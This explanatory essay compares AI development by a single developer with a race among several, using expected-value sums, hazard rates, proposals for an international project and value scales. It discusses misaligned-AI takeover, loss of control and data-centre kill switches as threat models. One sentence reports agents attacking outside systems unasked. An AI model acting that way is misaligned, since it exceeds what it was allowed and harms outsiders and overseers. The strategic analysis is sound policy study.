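# Estimating the cost of competition in AI development: one developer compared with several that race

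## The question and the terms it needs

Several organisations are trying to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) in the world, and each has reasons to get there first. The cost of competition is an estimate of how much better the long-run future would be, on average, if one organisation developed this AI without competitors. The estimate can be negative, which means that the rivalry does more good than harm.

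If a single group controls all AI development at the frontier, it can stop for six months to check its work without being overtaken. That group may be a company, a state project or a coalition. If five groups race instead, each chooses its own speed and how much effort to put into safety, and a large reward goes to whoever finishes first. The single group has time to be careful, but it has no rival to hold it in check if it is careless or malicious.

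### Expected value and the basic formula

Expected value is the usual tool for comparing gambles of this kind. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an AI project can end only in success, worth 1, or disaster, worth 0. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses this scale for the teams in its model of an AI race. If success has a probability of 0.8 (an invented figure), the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This is an average over many imagined repetitions, not the value of any actual outcome, and it is useful for comparing projects. A second project might succeed with probability 0.9 but lead to a future worth only half as much. Its expected value would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45, so on these numbers it is much worse than the first project, even though it is safer.

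The same sum works for a whole world. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Let *V* be the average value of the futures that follow if catastrophe does not happen, and *C* the value of what follows if it does. Then, for either world:

$EV = (1 - p) \times V + p \times C$

The cost of competition is the expected value with a single developer minus the expected value in a race:

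$\text{cost} = EV_{\text{single}} - EV_{\text{race}}$

*V* is an average over all outcomes short of catastrophe, including some very unpleasant ones. For example, a dictatorship whose rulers keep firm control of their AI lowers *V* but does not affect *p*, so including it in *p* as well would count it twice.

Setting *C* to zero is common and convenient but not necessary. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues surveyed expert statements and found that people who predict "extinction" often include outcomes in which humanity survives under permanent subjugation. Each extra point of risk reduces expected value a little less if some of those outcomes hold value, and more if some are worse than extinction.

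The formula measures value for everyone, but a developer deciding how fast to go may care about something much narrower. In the 2013 model, each team can value a rival's success less than its own. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms consider only their profits, which a disaster would end for both, and ignore harm to anyone else. A race can therefore make sense to every developer in it while lowering the expected value for the world.

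### What competition can change

Competition can change the chance of catastrophe, who holds power afterwards, and how well the surviving powers use the future. The chance of catastrophe is *p* in the formula, and the other two both go into *V*. A small example with invented numbers shows how they interact. It uses a scale where catastrophe is worth 0 and a future that goes about as well as it could is worth 100.

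Competition usually raises the probability of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes two incentives for a lab to speed up. Speeding up improves the lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and the lab bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. If the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent with a single developer and 20 percent in a race, and futures without catastrophe are worth 60 on average in both worlds, then the expected value is 0.9 × 60 = 54 with a single developer and 0.8 × 60 = 48 in a race. In this example, competition lowers expected value by 6 points.

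Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists ways in which rivalry could also improve safety: competitors scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could automate most of the tasks people do.) Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls this a race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Part of his evidence comes from hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He has an obvious stake in this account, and he grants in the same essay that the commercial race to the bottom is very real.

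Competition usually reduces the risk of narrow control, meaning lasting rule by a small group that does not answer to the rest of humanity. Forethought gives several reasons why a single project makes narrow control easier. The project would hold more resources than any one of several competing projects. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose malpractice or to notice that somebody had given the AI a secret loyalty. Without competitors, the project would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. A well-designed project could have checks and balances, but these would depend on policy, which its leaders could reverse more easily than they could abolish a rival.

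Suppose in the example that narrow control is worth 15 and every other future without catastrophe is worth 90. With a single developer, narrow control follows in 40 percent of the cases without catastrophe, so the average value of those cases is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 90 = 60, as before. In a race, it follows in only 20 percent, so the average rises to 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 90 = 75. The expected value is then 0.8 × 75 = 60 for the race and 0.9 × 60 = 54 for the single developer. The cost of competition is now minus 6, although the race is still twice as likely to end in catastrophe.

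Here too, competition can have the opposite effect, because the winner of a race may take everything. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first group to automate AI research could turn even a small lead into one that nobody can close, and then into military and economic supremacy. If that is right, a race that starts with five developers may still end with one dominant power.

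There is no standard answer to whether the future would be used better under one power or several. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), sets out considerations on both sides. Independent powers may fail to solve problems that they could solve together. They may pay for arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. They may race to settle space and burn up its resources, a result Bostrom takes from a model by the economist Robin Hanson. Evolutionary pressure among competitors may also push civilisation towards something nobody would have chosen. On the other side, having several powers provides remedies for some kinds of failure that a civilisation under one bad authority would lack. A state that adopts a ruinous economic system loses ground to its neighbours, its people can emigrate, and better societies elsewhere serve as models for reform.

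Suppose rivalry wastes some value, so that futures without narrow control are worth 80 after a race but still 90 after a single developer. The race's average falls from 75 to 67, and its expected value falls to 53.6. The cost of competition is then +0.4, or roughly zero. The sign has now changed twice under plausible changes to the inputs, so a firm view on one input is not enough to estimate the total.

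People who judge the question without numbers face the same difficulty. Forethought calls it "very unclear" whether merging the West's AGI projects into one would be good or bad, though its tentative best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. That comparison is also narrower than the one between the two worlds above, because the merged project would still have Chinese developers to race against.

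Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations of what AI will do. Someone who accepts the dominance doctrine will care most about who builds advanced AI first. Those who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI whoever builds it, so for them *p* matters far more than the other terms in the formula. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human jobs but neither ends civilisation nor lets one actor subdue the others. The long-run cost of competition would then probably be small in either direction, and the ordinary economics of monopoly would matter more.

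### Singleton, race, common rule and hazard

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton, but so could a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows because doing so is in their interest. A singleton could also contain a huge variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does.

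A unipolar world is one in which a single power outweighs all the others, while a multipolar world has several powers, none of which can overrule the rest. "Unipolar" is a looser term than "singleton", because a dominant state that cannot stop a rival from rising makes the world unipolar for a time without being a singleton. "Unipolar" and "multipolar" describe how power is spread, usually after the decisive technology exists, whereas "single developer" and "race" describe how the technology comes about. A company that controls all frontier AI is still subject to a government, at least at first, and if it shares what it builds, the world may stay multipolar. According to the dominance doctrine, a race may produce a singleton. People who argue about competition often infer the number of eventual powers from the number of developers, but that inference needs its own defence.

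A race is a situation in which several developers each choose their own pace and safety effort, with a reward for arriving first. Racing is a behaviour that developers in that situation may or may not choose. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm pick a speed from zero, which is a pause, to one, which they call racing. They study when two self-interested firms would hold back voluntarily, as rivals sometimes would if they all feared the same disaster.

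A common rule is a single limit on the pace of development that binds every developer while allowing several to continue to exist. It offers a way to lower the danger without handing everything to one group. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, does not qualify because, as Gan points out, it commits them to safety controls and audits but leaves each free to develop as fast as it likes. A proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closer. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he wants developers to commit to common limits that none will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

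The last term is hazard, the rate per month at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Hazards add up over time, but the sum is not itself a probability. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard *H* is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is

$p = 1 - e^{-H} = 1 - e^{-0.12} \approx 0.11$

or about 11 percent. The shortfall from 12 comes from the fact that catastrophe can strike only once. It is slight at low hazards and large at high ones: 10 percent a month for a year adds up to 1.2, which means a probability of about 70 percent.

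Hazard matters because the pace of development affects both the monthly danger and the number of months. Gan studies the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but spends longer at each level. If a slower pace stretches a dangerous year into two, the monthly hazard has to fall by more than half for the delay to reduce the total risk. At 0.4 percent a month over 24 months (again an invented figure), the probability of catastrophe is about 9 percent, slightly below the 11 percent for the single year. At 0.6 percent a month it would be over 13 percent, so the delay would increase the risk.

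### Where the question came from

Bostrom's note on singletons, which writes up remarks he first published in 2002, is about how a civilisation's decision-making is structured in the long run. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would end up with a singleton. AI companies were not his main subject, but he named AI as one technology that could give a single agency a decisive lead, and he listed dangerous arms races among the things a singleton could prevent. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) discussed the hypothesis that AI able to replace people in almost every field, including AI research, would greatly speed up technological progress. Two years later, they and Bostrom published the Oxford race model, in which teams trade safety for speed.

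The worry was familiar by 2018, when *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from a Foresight Institute strategy meeting, treated avoiding races that cut corners on safety as a primary concern. But there was not yet much to decide. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense even in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because the models then available were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two would be well worth having. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to.

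According to Fudenberg and Koh, other heads of American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that includes speed limits. He still opposes a halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

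## Specifying the two worlds to compare

The cost of competition is the difference in value between two worlds, so it depends on which two worlds are compared. "A single developer" can mean at least four things, which differ in how the developer came to be alone, who controls it, and whether anybody is still racing it.

### Four kinds of single developer

One company could pull so far ahead that its competitors stop mattering. This could happen without anyone deciding that it should, because if the dominance doctrine is right, being the first to automate AI research may be enough. Still, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) ranks a private company as less likely than a state or a coalition to end up ruling everyone, because the company's government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over. If the government did not step in, power would rest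 with the chief executive or, at best, the largest shareholders.

A government could instead merge the companies on its territory, or close all but one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the extreme version, in which the US government brings all AGI development into one project under its direct control. It might do so through the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the distribution of essential materials and facilities and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. This could amount to a ban on frontier training outside the project.

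A national project has no domestic rivals, but it may race foreign ones harder than before. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, describes a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and establish control over AI development worldwide. The team rates the risk of losing control of AI in this scenario as high, and gives the same rating to a world of lightly regulated private companies.

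Several governments could also sponsor and oversee one project together, but a coalition of democracies without China would still have Chinese rivals. Only a worldwide monopoly, such as a joint US-Chinese project, would have no outside rivals, and even then its members might run secret projects of their own.

Only the worldwide monopoly controls all development of the most capable AI. The other three count as single developers only while everyone else is too far behind to matter. It is easy to confuse these cases in an argument. For example, someone might claim that a single developer could safely pause for six months, which is true of a worldwide monopoly, and then that Washington could set up a single developer, which is true only of a national project.

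### Why a common rule is a third option

MIRI's team favours a strict common rule. It wants governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop frontier development everywhere, and eventually to agree on a halt. Under this option, it rates the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low, and the risk of locking in a bad regime or bad values as medium. The team regards loss of control as the default outcome of near-term superintelligence, so people who disagree with that will give these ratings less weight.

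Counting a common rule as either of the other two worlds distorts the estimated cost of competition, even though the race and the single developer are unchanged. In the earlier invented example, a single developer was worth 54 and a race 60, so the cost was minus 6. Suppose a common rule holds the probability of catastrophe to 12 percent and the surviving futures are worth 75, as in the race. Its expected value is 0.88 × 75 = 66. If an analyst counts it under "several developers" with the same weight as the race, that category averages 63 and the cost becomes minus 9. If the analyst instead counts it under "central control" with the same weight as the single developer, that category averages 60 and the cost becomes zero.

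People disagree about whether AI development is centralised when several developers are bound by a common rule. A commenter on Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's 2024 analysis of a single Western project, written for Forethought, thought that any regulation strict enough to work would amount to centralisation, because one body would decide who may train which models and how. Davidson replied that he and Hadshar call development centralised only when a single project does all the pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. A regulator that approves or refuses training runs does not have sole control of the resulting AI. Davidson's distinction is more useful here because sole control is what makes a monopoly dangerous to everyone else, though a regulator that can stop every developer would also have considerable power.

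### Who counts, when, and what stays the same

Anyone making an estimate has to decide which actors count as developers. Hadshar and Davidson use "Western" to mean mostly American. They assume that Google DeepMind is effectively a US company, because most of its data centres are there, and that AGI will come so soon that only the US and China will have plausible developers. If Western projects were spread over more countries, merging them would bring larger benefits, since racing is harder to regulate across borders, but it would also concentrate more power. A developer a year behind the leader may be too weak to check the leader's power but still strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Such a developer would then affect *p*, the probability of catastrophe, but hardly affect *V*, the average value of the other futures.

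The next choice is whether to count developers during the race or powers after it. The number of developers mostly affects *p*, the number of powers mostly affects *V*, and the two numbers can move in opposite directions. In a footnote, Hadshar and Davidson describe a case where merging American companies into one project would leave power more evenly spread, because separate companies would get so far ahead of China that the US came to dominate the world, while a merged project would be slow enough for China to keep up. They put little weight on this case because it requires many things to be true at once. A project that wins outright could also give its power away, for example by publishing its models.

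Then there is the question of what the two worlds have in common:

- **Start date.** A project that was alone from the beginning would never have felt pressure from rivals. A project that a government assembles today inherits existing companies, their habits and a race already under way.
- **Computing power.** If a merger pools everyone's chips, the merged project can train larger models sooner. If the government closes the other companies and leaves their chips idle, it cannot.
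- **Foreign rivals.** An analyst can hold their behaviour fixed or let them react. Most of the dispute about a national project turns on how they would react.
- **The people in charge.** Comparing a well-run monopoly with a badly regulated race mostly measures the difference between good and bad government.

One commenter proposed comparing the worlds at equal levels of AI capability rather than on equal dates, because the risks depend much more on what the AI can do than on the year. At a given capability, a merged project would probably be better protected than several separate ones. It might also reach that capability earlier, and the harm from having less time to prepare would be counted separately. The authors replied that equal capability does not make the worlds equal in other respects. If the US put all its resources into one project, China would have more reason to think that AGI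 was decisive and that the US wanted to dominate, and it would try harder to steal the technology.

Several commenters worried about the people in charge. One argued that a lone project would probably be less well managed than the best of several competing companies. Another had started drafting a similar post but stopped after considering who the Trump administration might appoint to lead a national project. Hadshar and Davidson think the gap between good and bad versions of each arrangement is much larger than the gap between one project and several.

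### Worlds with one developer, and the effect of creating one

A conditional comparison is about how good worlds with a single developer tend to be, while a causal comparison is about what would change if somebody centralised development now. The two are easy to confuse, but their answers differ whenever a third factor affects both the number of developers and the outcome.

The speed of takeoff may affect both the number of competing developers and the level of risk. According to *AGI and World Government*, the leading project gains more power over the rest of the world when AI progress is faster, lasts longer and depends less on outsiders. A fast takeoff is therefore more likely to leave a single leader. It also leaves less time to find and fix faults, whoever is leading.

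Here is an invented example with 1,000 equally likely futures, half with a fast takeoff and half with a slow one. Each cell shows how many futures end in catastrophe.

| Takeoff | Single developer | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Slow | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Both together | 125 of 500 (25%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

A single developer is safer than a race at either speed of takeoff. It looks much more dangerous in the bottom row because 80 percent of its futures have a fast takeoff, compared with 20 percent of the race's.

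If centralising doesn't affect the speed of takeoff, both worlds should have the same mix of speeds. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% with a single developer in every future, and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% with a race in every future. Under this assumption, centralising lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points, although single developers seemed to raise it by 9 points in the conditional comparison.

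The error can also go in the other direction. Hadshar and Davidson expect that one project would tend to go well in the same worlds where several would, because both need a competent US government. If competent governments are also the most likely to set up a joint project, worlds with joint projects will look good partly because their governments are competent.

CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, avoids this confusion by separating whether AI-automated research makes progress fast or gradual from whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. An estimate of the cost of competition can do the same by calculating it at each speed and then averaging the results.

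Conditional comparisons are useful. Someone who sees that one company has pulled far ahead learns something about the speed of takeoff, and should probably worry more. But the cost of competition is a causal quantity, so estimating it requires specifying the action that would reduce the number of competitors. For example, merging the American companies by law would provoke a different reaction from the Chinese government than quietly letting one of them buy the others.

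### Hadshar and Davidson on a single Western project

Hadshar and Davidson ask one such causal question: what would happen if the US merged its AGI projects, or shut down all but the leader, while China carried on?

Much of their answer depends on the American lead. The larger the lead, the less reason the US has to race, so a faster American project may race less. Suppose the US would reach human-level AI in 24 months and China in 30 (invented figures), a lead of six months. If pooling all the chips brings the American date forward to 20 months, the lead grows to ten, and the US can spend up to ten months on safety and still be no later than China. That time would come between human-level and superintelligent AI, when the authors think a pause is most valuable.

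The paradox holds only if China's date doesn't change. If China responds by merging its own projects and gets there in 24 months, the American lead shrinks to four months and the merger has made matters worse. China might also try to slow the US down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. The merged American project could lose speed through bureaucracy or because fewer teams are trying out ideas. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead. The paper reaches no firm conclusion about the overall effect, but its best guess is that racing between the two countries would intensify.

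Information security is similarly mixed. The main worry is theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A single project has fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and closer help from the government. But some risks grow with a project's size. In a toy example from the comments, three companies with 100 employees each become one national project with 1,000, which gives a spy more people to approach. A single project might also attract more serious attacks, and sooner. The authors conclude that merging would probably do more to protect weights from weaker thieves than from China, which is among the most capable and would have the strongest motive.

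They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove rivals that could expose wrongdoing, and it would draw the project closer to the state. The President has limited time, so the government can be more deeply involved in one project than in five. That involvement makes the project and the government less independent of each other. The rest of the world would also have less access to advanced AI. A commenter objected that people could surely wait a few more years for the benefits. The reply was that even a short period of great inequality in access could make permanent dictatorship more likely and leave fewer groups able to shape what comes after.

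They tentatively conclude against centralising for this reason and because they think that, given China, a merger would not reduce the risk of AI takeover by much. They think the government could regulate racing between American companies without merging them. They also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people in the field do, and they have not modelled the trade-off. A reader who thinks takeover is much more likely could accept most of their analysis and still favour centralising, but only if that reader also believed a merger would reduce the risk.

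### Replies from the comments

One commenter, whom another identifies as John Wentworth, thought the analysis had left out the most important consideration, which was that centralising would probably slow AI progress massively. He did not count the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, as a counterexample, because he thought it was the first serious Western effort and so replaced no existing projects. He preferred the example of nuclear fusion, where, by his account, many small projects were learning quickly in the 1960s until one faction won the funding for a few large machines of a single design, and progress then became very slow. Others disputed this history. One suspected that fusion became centralised because it was hard, and that the field had been waiting for better magnets, materials and electronics.

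The authors agreed that they had treated a slowdown only as a threat to the American lead, when it might also allow more time for safety. But they did not favour untargeted bureaucratic delay that also makes a project less competent. The earlier hazard calculation supports their caution, since months lost to paperwork may not lower the monthly hazard by much.

Another commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of good and bad AIs. The commenter argued that the world should draw as few balls as possible, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so one bad AI could be fatal. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of producing a disastrous system, five projects have about a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one. But if all five used the same flawed method, they would tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one disastrous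 system would stay closer to 5 percent.

Davidson answered that one good project might save the rest, either by finding a way to align AI and sharing the method or by producing strong evidence that the usual training methods are dangerous. He would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. He expected this argument to be the stronger one at the capability levels of the time and for the next few years, but conceded that the balance could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors.

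The same commenter applied similar reasoning to theft. If a thief has a 50 percent chance of success against one central project, and a 33 percent chance against each of three when the thief's resources are split between them, the chance of at least one success rises to about 70 percent. The authors granted that a single project would probably be more secure, but thought the relevant question was whether several could be secure enough. One of them expected that the US government could protect two to five projects very strongly.

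In a later exchange, Davidson said that other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were better than six. The best number of developers may be more than one but fewer than the market would support, a possibility that the usual framing of the question leaves out.

### An international project

In January 2026, Forethought published a series of notes on AGI development by a group of governments. The central proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The proposal's two main aims are to give one project at least a temporary monopoly on AGI and to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

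The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four would be included for their role in the semiconductor supply chain. The US would hold 52 percent of the votes and could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the US could block them but not make them alone.

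Physical safeguards would back up the voting. Half the computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could unlock them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These measures would guard against the US building AGI with its partners and then seizing the data centres.

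Hadshar and Davidson's paradox applies here too. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, which would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts the earlier arrival in return for a lead long enough for the project to stop and start development at will. Whether the lead would be that long depends on China, which could join but would not be a founder. Countries that stayed outside but refrained from training frontier models would get a share of the equity, access to AI services and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

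The boundary between a single developer and a common rule is not entirely clear in this plan. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the same note, would let member countries train models with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, if the project approved and they accepted checks that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Another note, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), would likewise restrict only the most dangerous capabilities while promoting useful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether this is technically feasible. If it is, a single developer could build the AI that improves AI while many others build other kinds of AI.

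Forethought does not currently plan to take this research further. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, the author also expresses growing doubts that an international project is desirable, because the author now thinks an explosive takeoff is less likely and ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly. Intelsat's own position did not last either. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, it faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and was privatised in 2001.

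### Centralising only pre-training

Hadshar and Davidson's analysis briefly mentions a narrower proposal, which a comment below it describes in more detail. One closely monitored project would do all the pre-training, assess the models for catastrophic risks, and do only as much further training as those two jobs require. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and compete to sell access.

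Western companies would no longer race to build the most powerful underlying model, because only one project could increase the computing power used for pre-training. That project could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying, because it would sell nothing to the public. The race with China would continue. In the formula, one would assume a single Western developer when estimating much of *p*, but several competing Western companies when estimating *V*.

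The weak point is that the project would still have the best models before anyone else. It would even be allowed to turn them into agents that do AI research, since it would need these for its own work. According to the comment, it is not yet clear whether anyone could limit such a project's power.

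## Choosing a scale for long-run value

After choosing two worlds to compare, an analyst has to score the possible outcomes in each. In the first invented example, narrow control scored 15 points out of 100 and catastrophe scored 0, but scores like these don't come from any measurement.

### Zero and unit

The zero and unit of a value scale are conventions, as they are for temperature. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the cost of competition unchanged. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the cost 100 times larger but cannot change its sign. But once the scores of two outcomes have fixed the scale, the score of every other outcome is a disputable moral claim.

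*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), an essay series partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, sets the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1. The best feasible future is defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On this scale, the earlier scores out of 100 become fractions of 1.

Each fraction represents the chance of the best feasible future in a gamble where the alternative is extinction. If someone thinks guaranteed narrow control is exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction, they score narrow control at 0.3. Judging a gamble to be better doesn't commit anyone to taking it, because it may still be wrong to impose such a risk on other people.

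Scoring a future worse than extinction requires a different gamble, because any gamble between extinction and the best future is at least as good as extinction. The new gamble is between the terrible future and the best one, with the chance of the best future set so that the gamble is as good as extinction. If that chance is one in six, the terrible future scores −0.2, because 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × (−0.2) = 0.

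In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) also starts from zero, giving death that value and calling this a free normalisation. But he then has to add a constant to his measure of wellbeing, because his standard formula would otherwise make living worse than being dead. The constant affects how much better an ordinary life is than death, so unlike the zero point, it can't be chosen freely.

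### Scoring AI control, narrow control and futures worse than extinction

Extinction scores zero by convention, but the convention doesn't set a score for a permanent loss of human control. MacAskill puts misaligned AI takeover at roughly zero too, which is reasonable but needs an argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that it is far from certain that deploying a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that a society run by AI systems could come close to the best feasible future if those systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it. An AI that caused large-scale suffering could push the score below zero.

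In the first example, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent with a single developer and 20 percent with a race. Scoring catastrophe at 0.3 instead of zero adds 0.03 to the single developer's expected value and 0.06 to the race's, so the cost of competition falls by 0.03. A score of −0.3 raises it by 0.03.

Narrow control, which followed in 40 percent of the single developer's surviving futures and 20 percent of the race's, matters more in that example. With catastrophe back at zero, and *n* as the score of narrow control:

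$EV_{\text{single}} = 0.9 \times (0.4n + 0.6 \times 0.9)$

$EV_{\text{race}} = 0.8 \times (0.2n + 0.8 \times 0.9)$

The difference between them is $0.2n - 0.09$. The probabilities are the same in every row below.

| Score of narrow control | Single developer | Race | Cost of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.738 | 0.688 | +0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.624 | −0.03 |
| −0.2 | 0.414 | 0.544 | −0.13 |

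The estimated effect of competition changes sign at a value of 0.45. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether competition does harm, because one imagines complacent rulers who leave everyone rich and mostly free, while the other imagines a cruel dictatorship that lasts for millions of years.

Each of these scores is also an average. A score of 0.3 could mean that all the futures are mediocre, or that 60 percent of them score 0.7 and 40 percent score −0.3. An analyst who reports only the average hides the second possibility, which matters to anyone anxious to avoid the worst outcomes.

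How bad a future is depends on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. In a footnote, MacAskill reports from draft work that, allowing for moral uncertainty, he would give bads about four to ten times as much weight as goods. A hypothetical future might have goods that add 0.5 to its score and bads that subtract 0.1 before weighting. At a weight of four, its score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is mildly good. At a weight of ten, its score is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which is much worse than extinction.

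### How hard a near-best future is to reach

The example also assumed that every surviving future without narrow control scores 0.9, which is the threshold for a "near-best" future in Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), *No Easy Eutopia*. *No Easy Eutopia* calls a future "mostly-great" if it reaches 0.5, and argues that few futures will reach even that by default.

"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live more or less as they like, war has ended, and animals suffer very little. This society could still miss out on most of the available value. If value grows with the number of good lives, a civilisation that stays in one solar system may achieve a billionth of what one spread across a galaxy could. Society might also own digital minds as property and mistreat them badly. Or it might fill the future with blissful beings who have no friendships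 or knowledge, which would be a triumph if only experience matters but a disaster if friendship and knowledge matter too. The inhabitants might never notice the mistake, since most of them would be getting what they wanted.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many factors. Suppose there are ten. A future that scores 0.9 on each has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so it is not mostly-great. A future that scores 1 on nine factors and 0.1 on the last has a value of only 0.1, even though its average score is higher.

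The product is a useful picture of how one flaw can ruin a future, but as *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out, factors between zero and one can never produce a negative total, and futures of negative value are easy to imagine. The essay also notes that with hundreds of factors, an average future might be worth 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. The result then depends almost entirely on how many factors one chooses to count.

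If most surviving futures do fall far short, competition has more room to improve them. A race that raises the probability of catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent matches a single developer in expected value only if its surviving futures are worth an eighth more on average, since 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. If a single developer's surviving futures average 0.9, the race's would have to average more than 1, the maximum by definition. But MacAskill expects surviving futures to average less than 0.1. If a single developer's average 0.1, the race's would have to average only 0.1125.

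A demanding view of the best future can also strengthen the case for a single developer. In the example, competition is the better choice if narrow control is less than half as good as the other surviving futures. If those futures score 0.9, narrow control has to score below 0.45, which is easy to believe. If they score 0.1, it has to score below 0.05, and it is much harder to be confident that a small ruling group would achieve less than half of even that.

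Low scores on this scale are easy to misread because they compare a future only with what was possible. A reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren or neutral. It may be wonderful for everyone in it.

### What a year's delay costs

A single developer can wait, so an estimate needs a price for waiting. Suppose an analyst discounts value at 3 percent a year, meaning that the same good counts for about 3 percent less if it arrives a year later. If catastrophe has a probability of 20 percent today and the probability after a year's delay is $p_1$, the delay pays only if

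$\frac{1 - p_1}{1.03} > 0.8$

This requires $p_1$ to be below 17.6 percent, so the year has to cut the risk by more than 2.4 percentage points. A five-year delay would have to cut it by nearly 13 points, to about 7 percent. An eight-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely, because discounting would reduce the value by more than the 20 percent expected loss from the risk.

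Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reaches an almost opposite conclusion. He estimates that each second of delay in settling space loses the potential for about 10²⁹ human lives if the stars of the Virgo Supercluster could power simulated minds, and more than ten trillion if only biological humans are counted. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

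On Bostrom's figure, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year and a starting risk of 20 percent, a cut of one full percentage point justifies a delay of only about five months. The difference comes almost entirely from whether distant value counts. Bostrom's argument holds under some discounting, but at 3 percent a year, anything a century away counts for only about a twentieth of its full value, and the billions of years that his result depends on count for almost nothing.

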